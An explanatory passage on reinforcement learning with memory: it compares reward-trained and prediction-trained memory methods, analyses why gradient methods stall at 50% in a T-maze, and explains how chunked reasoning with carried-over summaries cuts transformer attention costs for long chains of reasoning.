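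Over ten random seeds, the new reward-trained method did better on average in all five tasks, and its best version from each run had the highest median score. The second comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because its results fluctuated more, and larger fluctuations tend to raise the best score out of 100 evaluations. However, the prediction-trained methods could store more in memory. In the treatment task, for example, their memory held a list of three numbers, while the new method's held one of three labels. The experiments didn't include an ordinary recurrent network trained for reward, so they don't show whether the new method improves on that older method.

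The method provably approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but this point may be far from the best policy. In the T-maze, let the memory match the cue with probability $(1+m)/2$ at the junction, and let the program turn in the direction its memory indicates with probability $(1+u)/2$. The chance of turning correctly is

$$\frac{1 + mu}{2}.$$

If the program starts with $m = u = 0$, changing either one alone leaves the chance of success at 50%, because storing the cue doesn't help if the policy ignores the memory, and following the memory doesn't help if it contains nothing useful. Even with both at 0.1, the chance is only 50.5%, a difference that would take thousands of runs to detect. A summary trained to predict the next observation has a similar problem, because the cue doesn't affect what the program observes anywhere in the corridor.

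### Language models that reason in text

Reinforcement learning also trains language models to solve problems by writing out their reasoning. Each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word, and the state is normally the whole text so far. This makes the process first-order, but a standard transformer needs about 288 million comparisons between tokens to write 24,000 tokens of reasoning. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a method that splits the reasoning into stretches and carries only a bounded piece of text from each stretch to the next. If the model starts afresh every 8,000 tokens, the number of comparisons falls to about 96 million, plus a little more for the text carried over. For 96,000 tokens, it falls from 4.6 billion to 384 million. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the length either way, so total computation falls by a smaller percentage. The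 model writes the carried text as a summary for itself, and it has to learn in training what to include. If it leaves out an intermediate result that a later step needs, it has to work out the result again or guess.
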